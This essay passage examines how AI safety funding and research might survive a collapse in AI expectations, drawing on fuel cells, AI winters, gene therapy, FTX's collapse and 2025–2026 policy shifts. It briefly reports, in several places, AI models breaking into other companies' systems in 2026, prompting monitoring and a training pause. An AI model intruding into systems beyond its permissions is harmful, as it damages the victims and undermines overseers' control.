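A few studies involve people somewhat like these groups. Lundgren and Tallberg separately analysed respondents with high incomes, advanced education and managerial or professional jobs. Compared with other respondents, they cared less about putting safety before innovation but more about putting governments, rather than companies, in charge. If officials think the same way, labs will find it hard to gain authority to regulate themselves. But few people in such jobs write laws, and the researchers describe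 the comparison as exploratory.

The closest evidence on investors comes from *How to Disclose?* (2026), a study of crowdfunding. When project creators explicitly described how they used AI, potential backers suspected them less of exaggerating and thought them more competent. These perceptions were associated with a greater willingness to pledge money. If investors in labs react similarly, Anthropic's detailed account of its models' break-ins may have helped it more than its brief mention of extinction. But crowdfunding backers usually risk small sums on gadgets or games, and the study wasn't about safety.

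*Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* (Merritt, Dominski and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 2,000 American and British managers, who influence what their companies buy. It examined whether middle managers hold up the adoption of AI, not whether a lab's warnings attract or repel them. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) is more relevant to job applicants because it surveyed AI researchers. It asked them to imagine working at a company whose largest model they believed to have subjective experience, and varied whether the company had safeguards. But the safeguards concerned the model's welfare, and the survey measured the researchers' support for the project rather than whether they would take the job.

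The missing experiment would not be hard to design. Researchers could give professional investors a prospectus either with or without its warnings of extinction, and ask what they would pay for the shares. They could also show engineers a job advertisement that either mentions or omits a pledge to delay unsafe models, and count the applications.

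## Historical comparison: what happens when expectations collapse

Historians and sociologists have compared what happened after promising technologies disappointed people. These comparisons suggest what might happen to labs' safety work if investors lost faith in AI. They are weaker evidence about causes, because a field that loses its reputation usually has other troubles at the same time.

Expectations of AI could collapse in several ways. The technology may do less than its makers promised, causing investors to leave. A lab may fail to take the precautions it promised, and someone may get hurt. Or a predicted danger may not arrive on time, and people may stop listening to warnings. These failures can affect safety work differently. A lab whose products disappoint has less money for safety, while a lab that causes an accident may have to spend more on it.

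### How fields survive disappointment

Stationary fuel cells, which supply buildings with electricity and heat, were briefly famous in the German-speaking world. In 2001 the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* ran 120 articles on fuel cells, compared with 170 on the death of Princess Diana in 1997. Attention and hopes then fell sharply. Siemens and its partners gave up a one-megawatt project in 2002 because nobody made a gas turbine small enough for it.

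Yet most of the research and development continued. Conference series kept going, and the European Union assigned an extra €2.8 billion to hydrogen and fuel cells for 2005 to 2015. People had lowered their hopes for the technology but had not changed their minds about the larger energy problems it might help solve. By then the promises had also become programmes and budgets, as the promise–requirement cycle predicts, and these did not depend on newspaper coverage.

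*Strategic responses to fuel cell hype and disappointment* (Konrad, Markard and colleagues, 2012) found that an organisation's sensitivity to the disappointment after the hype depended on how the technology fitted its strategy, how much it needed outsiders' approval, and its role in the wider field. Fuel cells survived, but the study also found that the overall pace and direction of innovation changed.

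Van Lente, Spitters and Peine (2013), in *Comparing technological hype cycles*, studied internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductivity, and concluded that patterns of hype "vary a lot". A field's ability to cope with disappointment depended on how expectations at different levels affected one another. For AI, this suggests that one disappointing model would do limited damage as long as people still believed AI as a whole would transform the economy. If they lost that belief, labs might struggle to raise money even with a good model.

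Biotechnology has had more abrupt collapses. *Hope Against Hype* (Brown, 2003) explains them with an argument from van Lente's thesis. As doubts grow, a technology's advocates have to make stronger claims to keep their supporters, until the effort becomes too great and support suddenly collapses. This happened to xenotransplantation in Britain. The drug company Novartis almost overnight withdrew its funding from Imutran, the leading British firm, just as reports leaked that negative findings had been concealed.

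The people who make a promise often don't suffer the losses when it fails. In Iceland, the government promoted a plan to let the company deCODE use the population's genetic records, and many citizens put large sums into deCODE's shares. By 2002 the shares had lost more than 90% of their value. According to Brown, the investors and scientists drawn to a promise tend to move to a new field whose promises have not yet failed.

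Brown also describes how hype can weaken safety rules before any collapse. Regulators weigh risks against expected benefits, so exaggerated benefits can make a serious risk look acceptable. Hopes for xenotransplantation helped justify some of the most severe experiments on primates that British law allowed.

### Why Gartner's curve is a poor guide

Many people expect hype to follow a curve that Jackie Fenn of the consultancy Gartner drew in 1995. The curve rises to a "Peak of Inflated Expectations", falls into a "Trough of Disillusionment" and climbs to a "Plateau of Productivity". If every technology followed it, a lab could wait out a bust, knowing that a recovery would follow.

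*The hype cycle model* (Dedehayir and Steinert, 2016) looked for this pattern in Gartner's own technology databases and found that the evidence did not fit it consistently. The way Gartner makes its charts may explain some of the inconsistency. Its analysts argue over where to place each technology, and the results are partly a matter of judgment. One analyst told researchers that a technology placed too far along the curve stays there until the market catches up, because moving it back would mean admitting a mistake, although Gartner has sometimes moved technologies back. Another said that on one chart a technology now has a maximum "shelf life" of three years, so it may disappear from it before anyone can see whether the technology recovered.

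The charts can also influence what they describe. Some large American banks have used them to allocate their innovation budgets, and some vendors have changed their plans to fit them. If a company loses customers because Gartner has put its product in the trough, that loss is not evidence that technologies naturally follow the hype cycle.

The hype cycle curve has not helped to time the AI boom. Gartner put generative AI in the trough in 2025, but around the same time the AI researcher Ted Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, thought it was only just approaching the peak. Anthropic's revenue kept growing rapidly well into 2026.

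Senator proposes three ways a boom can end. In disillusionment, money leaves the field. In realism, the excitement settles gradually as people learn what the technology is good for. In an "explosion", the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world. This model is more useful than a single curve because it allows for success, but it can't be used to predict which ending will occur.

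### Two AI winters, one of them doubtful

AI researchers call the periods when their field lost money and respect "AI winters". In the usual account, the first began with the mathematician James Lighthill's 1973 report on British AI research. According to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), Lighthill saw real gains in factory automation and in using computers to study the brain, but dismissed most work on building intelligent machines for their own sake.

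Lighthill's verdict was less independent than it looked. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found in Lighthill's papers that the Science Research Council, which funded much of this research, had steered him beforehand. Lighthill spent 39 working days on the job. Communications of the ACM's *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* goes further and describes the commission as a way to justify withdrawing money from one controversial laboratory, Donald Michie's at Edinburgh. Lighthill, hardly a neutral judge, later claimed that the shake-up had "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish", with Michie sidelined.

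AI research as a whole kept growing in the 1970s. The Association for Computing Machinery's AI group grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978. American military funding did become harder to get, but Congress had restricted it in 1973 because of concern about military influence over universities during the Vietnam War. The famous laboratories that relied on this money suffered most, and their researchers were the most likely to write memoirs, which may be why people remember the decade as a disaster.

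The bust of the late 1980s followed a boom in expert systems, programs that apply hundreds of rules gathered from human specialists. The computer maker DEC said two of them saved it more than $40 million a year. Start-ups multiplied, and in 1983 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began a large programme that included a self-driving military vehicle. Drew McDermott, a Yale professor, warned at the field's main American conference in 1984 that inflated expectations could end in disaster. In his worst case, every start-up fails and "everybody hurriedly changes the names of their research projects to something else".

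Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* recounts how companies that had bought software to replace experts found that they needed new experts to maintain it. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its systems. DARPA abandoned its autonomous vehicle project at the end of 1987 and shifted its computing funds towards fast numerical machines. Private investors stopped backing AI start-ups, grants became harder to get, and attendance at AI conferences fell from its 1986 peak until about 1999.

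Much AI work continued under other names. Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms* describes how companies rebranded rule-based programs as "business logic". Neural networks, the basis of today's models, developed largely as machine learning and pattern recognition, often outside the leading AI centres. The loss of faith in expert systems also made room for rival ideas. Universities changed more slowly than companies and kept teaching AI.

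Germany had a similar experience. Hirsch-Kreinsen (2023) reports in *Artificial intelligence* that private funding for the new AI institutes shrank enough to threaten their existence, and that many companies drastically cut their own AI research. But the boom left a network of institutes that one German scientist considered unequalled in Europe, and academic research continued with more modest aims.

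Galanos (2023), in *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, objects to the word "winter" because it implies that AI is a single technology and that busts return like the seasons. The objection is a good one, because investors in the 1980s abandoned a particular product and a label, and researchers who needed neither had a better chance of carrying on.

### Gene therapy after Jesse Gelsinger

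In 1999 there was a failure of care in a gene therapy trial. Jesse Gelsinger, who was 18, died on September 17, four days after researchers at the University of Pennsylvania gave him a virus carrying a working copy of a gene. He had a metabolic disorder, and the trial was testing whether the virus was safe. According to *Raising Gene Therapy for Unmet Medical Needs in Japan*, he did not meet the trial's criteria, and nobody told him about the risk that researchers had seen in other primates. The magazine Distillations reports that James Wilson, who directed the university's gene therapy institute, had a stake in the company that owned the technology. Wilson denied that money had affected the study.

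The government used its power to stop the work. Halim reports in *Gene Therapy Institute Faces Uphill Battle* that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) suspended all eight of the institute's trials on January 21, 2000. The university eventually closed the programme and paid the government $514,000. In 2005 Wilson accepted five years of restrictions on his research with human subjects.

The damage spread far beyond Pennsylvania. Live Science's *A tragic gene therapy death that stalled the field for a decade* describes a loss of public and private funding. However, WIRED (2013) points out that the dotcom crash wiped out investment in biotechnology at about the same time, so the death can't explain the whole loss. Then, between 2002 and 2004, five of the 20 children in European trials for a severe immune disorder developed leukaemia. This time the treatment was at fault, because the virus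 had inserted its gene next to one that can cause cancer. Science News' *How gene therapy overcame high-profile failures* quotes the gene therapy researcher Guangping Gao as calling what followed a "five-to-10-year dark age". Some laboratories closed and others switched to different research.

Safety work did better than the field as a whole. The FDA demanded closer monitoring of trials, and the rules on informing patients became stricter. *Viral Vectors in Gene Therapy* credits the field's recovery partly to committed researchers who kept working on safer ways to deliver genes while funding and industry support declined. However, Brown notes that in 2003 the British government promised £10 million to revive gene therapy research, about six months after the leukaemia cases had halted trials. Europe approved its first gene therapy in 2012, according to *Biological Barriers for Drug Delivery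 and Development of Innovative Therapeutic Approaches*.

After Jesse Gelsinger's publicized death from gene therapy, researchers had to improve safety before they could bring the technology back. An accident at an AI lab might have the same effect, but it could also reduce funding for careful rivals, as Gelsinger's death apparently did.

### The loss of FTX's money

AI safety research lost a major funder when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. That February, people around FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had launched the Future Fund, which planned to give away at least $100 million that year. By September it had committed about $160 million to causes that included reducing risks from AI and pandemics. When FTX collapsed, the fund's staff resigned and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants.

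FTX's creditors could try to recover even grants that had already been paid out. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, said it would return a $1.25 million grant. Effective Ventures, a group of charities, later agreed to repay about $27 million. Open Philanthropy, the largest remaining funder, paused most of its new commitments in this area and raised its standards for grants.

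Anthropic kept the roughly $500 million that FTX had invested earlier in 2022 because FTX had bought shares with it. In 2024 the bankruptcy managers sold those shares to other investors for around $1.3 billion. Charities that had relied on gifts from the same fortune were left with budget shortfalls when it collapsed.

FTX collapsed for reasons unrelated to AI's abilities or dangers. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks after FTX filed for bankruptcy, and interest in AI safety soon grew. By December 2023 OpenAI was offering $10 million in grants for alignment research, so some of the new money came from a company whose models the research was supposed to make safe.

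### From safety to competitiveness

In 2025 AI safety lost political support while governments' hopes for AI were rising. At the Paris AI summit that February, US Vice President JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. The United States and Britain both declined to sign the summit's declaration. Three days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which would focus on threats such as cyberattacks and weapons, and no longer on bias or freedom of speech. In June the United States also dropped "safety" from its institute's name.

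These changes came after President Trump took office in January and cancelled his predecessor's executive order on AI, and after the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek made competition seem more urgent. They can't have been a response to disappointing technology. Officials became more hopeful about AI and less willing to talk about its risks, whereas Brown expected hopes and fears about a technology to inflate each other.

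Britain's institute largely continued its work on extreme risks after its name changed. It kept studying dangerous capabilities, and in July 2025 it announced a £15 million fund for alignment research with several partners. Its work on bias had less protection because it did not fit the new name. Similarly, in the 1990s, researchers dropped the name "AI" when it became less fashionable and continued their work under another.

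A week before the summit, Google revised its principles to remove a promise not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. But Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published safety frameworks within days of the summit, as they had promised in Seoul. The political change may have weakened the labs' pledges more later, since Anthropic cited governments' new priorities when it dropped its pause pledge in February 2026.

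### GPT-5 and the people who had warned

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, after Sam Altman compared using it to talking to an expert with a PhD. Many users saw little improvement and missed the older model it replaced, which OpenAI brought back for paying customers within days. Senator observed that the release made people more sceptical that larger models alone would lead to AGI.

Two days after the release, David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI, wrote on X that the "Doomer narratives were wrong." He argued that AI was not advancing rapidly towards superintelligence and that no company was pulling away from its rivals. In effect, he treated a disappointing product as proof that a predicted danger had not arrived.

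That was premature. Even "AI 2027" did not place its crisis in August 2025, and GPT-5 fit the existing trend. METR estimated that it had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take people about two hours and 17 minutes, compared with about an hour and a half for a model OpenAI had released in April. Users had judged GPT-5 by how much better it felt in conversation, which is a poor measure of how long it can work alone. About a year later, models were breaking into other companies' systems.

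The disappointment seems to have had little effect on money or commitments. In September Anthropic raised $13 billion, and in October OpenAI's employees sold shares at a $500 billion valuation. OpenAI kept the safeguards against biological misuse that it had applied to GPT-5, its strictest yet. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 seven weeks after the model's release. Evidently, a technology's reputation can suffer for a month without damaging safety work if investors stay and legislators have already drafted a law.

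### Official concern returns

After the break-ins of summer 2026, many officials changed their tone again, including Newsom and, to a lesser extent, President Trump. In November, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to his office's statement *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

The labs changed their practices as well as their tone. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and built costly new monitoring. As in gene therapy, an actual failure led to safeguards that years of warnings had not. But the FDA could suspend every gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania, whereas OpenAI itself decided when to stop and resume training.

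The models kept getting more capable, but someone who judged the danger by official concern would have thought it was fading in 2025 and growing again in 2026.

### If the money ran out

When FTX collapsed, AI safety lost money, but its supporters still believed that AI was dangerous. In 2025 it lost political favour while the labs were still growing. It has never lost money and support at the same time, but a funding bust could easily cause that, because people who decide that AI is overrated may also decide that it is harmless.

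Labs would then have to choose which safety work to keep. Bakker and Budde found in *Technological hype and disappointment* that the end of the hydrogen boom did the most damage where high expectations had not yet turned into stable institutions and long-term commitments. By that standard, misuse filters and model-weight protection are fairly safe from cuts, since customers expect them and they protect the company's own property. California's SB 53 would still require a large lab to follow its published safety framework, but it sets no minimum safety budget or staffing level.

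Research on controlling superintelligence is more exposed to cuts. It brings in no revenue now, and its main justification is a forecast that investors would just have stopped believing. It resembles the ambitious research that Lighthill wanted to cut, while the filters resemble the factory automation he praised. Some of it could survive if labs described it more modestly. For example, tools for reading a model's internal activity could help engineers find out why a product fails.

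Computing contracts would make the cuts deeper. Suppose a lab spends $20 billion a year, all of what it receives from customers and investors. Contracts it cannot cancel take $14 billion, and safety research takes $600 million of the remaining $6 billion. If its income falls by a quarter, to $15 billion, only $1 billion is left after the contracts. In general, when contracts fix a share c of spending and income falls by a fraction f, everything else has to fall by

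f ÷ (1 − c).

In this example, the cut is 0.25 ÷ 0.3, or 83 percent. If safety research took only its proportional share, its budget would fall from $600 million to $100 million. A lab could reduce the cut by borrowing or renegotiating its contracts. It might also have computing power that customers no longer wanted, which its safety researchers could use cheaply.

Today's labs are much stronger businesses than the expert-systems companies were. Senator puts investment in AI at around $1 billion in 1985, compared with more than $252 billion of corporate investment in 2024. The start-ups of the 1980s struggled to sell tools that were expensive to maintain, whereas Anthropic took in $17 billion in a single quarter of 2026. A lab with that much revenue could lose its investors and still pay a safety team. But Anthropic must also pay for long computing contracts, and some of its customers are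 young companies that depend on investors too, so its revenue might fall in the same bust.

Safety research also has fewer institutions to sustain it through a downturn than AI had in the 1990s. Neural network research survived partly because professors in Toronto and elsewhere could pursue it without the leading laboratories' approval. Much of today's safety research needs access to the newest models, which only the labs can give, and a lab can close a team far faster than a university can close a department. OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team even during a boom. Nonprofits and government institutes offer some protection, but nonprofits can lose a funder suddenly, as they did in 2022, and governments can change their priorities.

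A bust could make some of this research less urgent, because labs with less money would train fewer large models. But the models they had already trained would still exist, and a lab desperate for revenue would have a strong reason to sell them with fewer checks.
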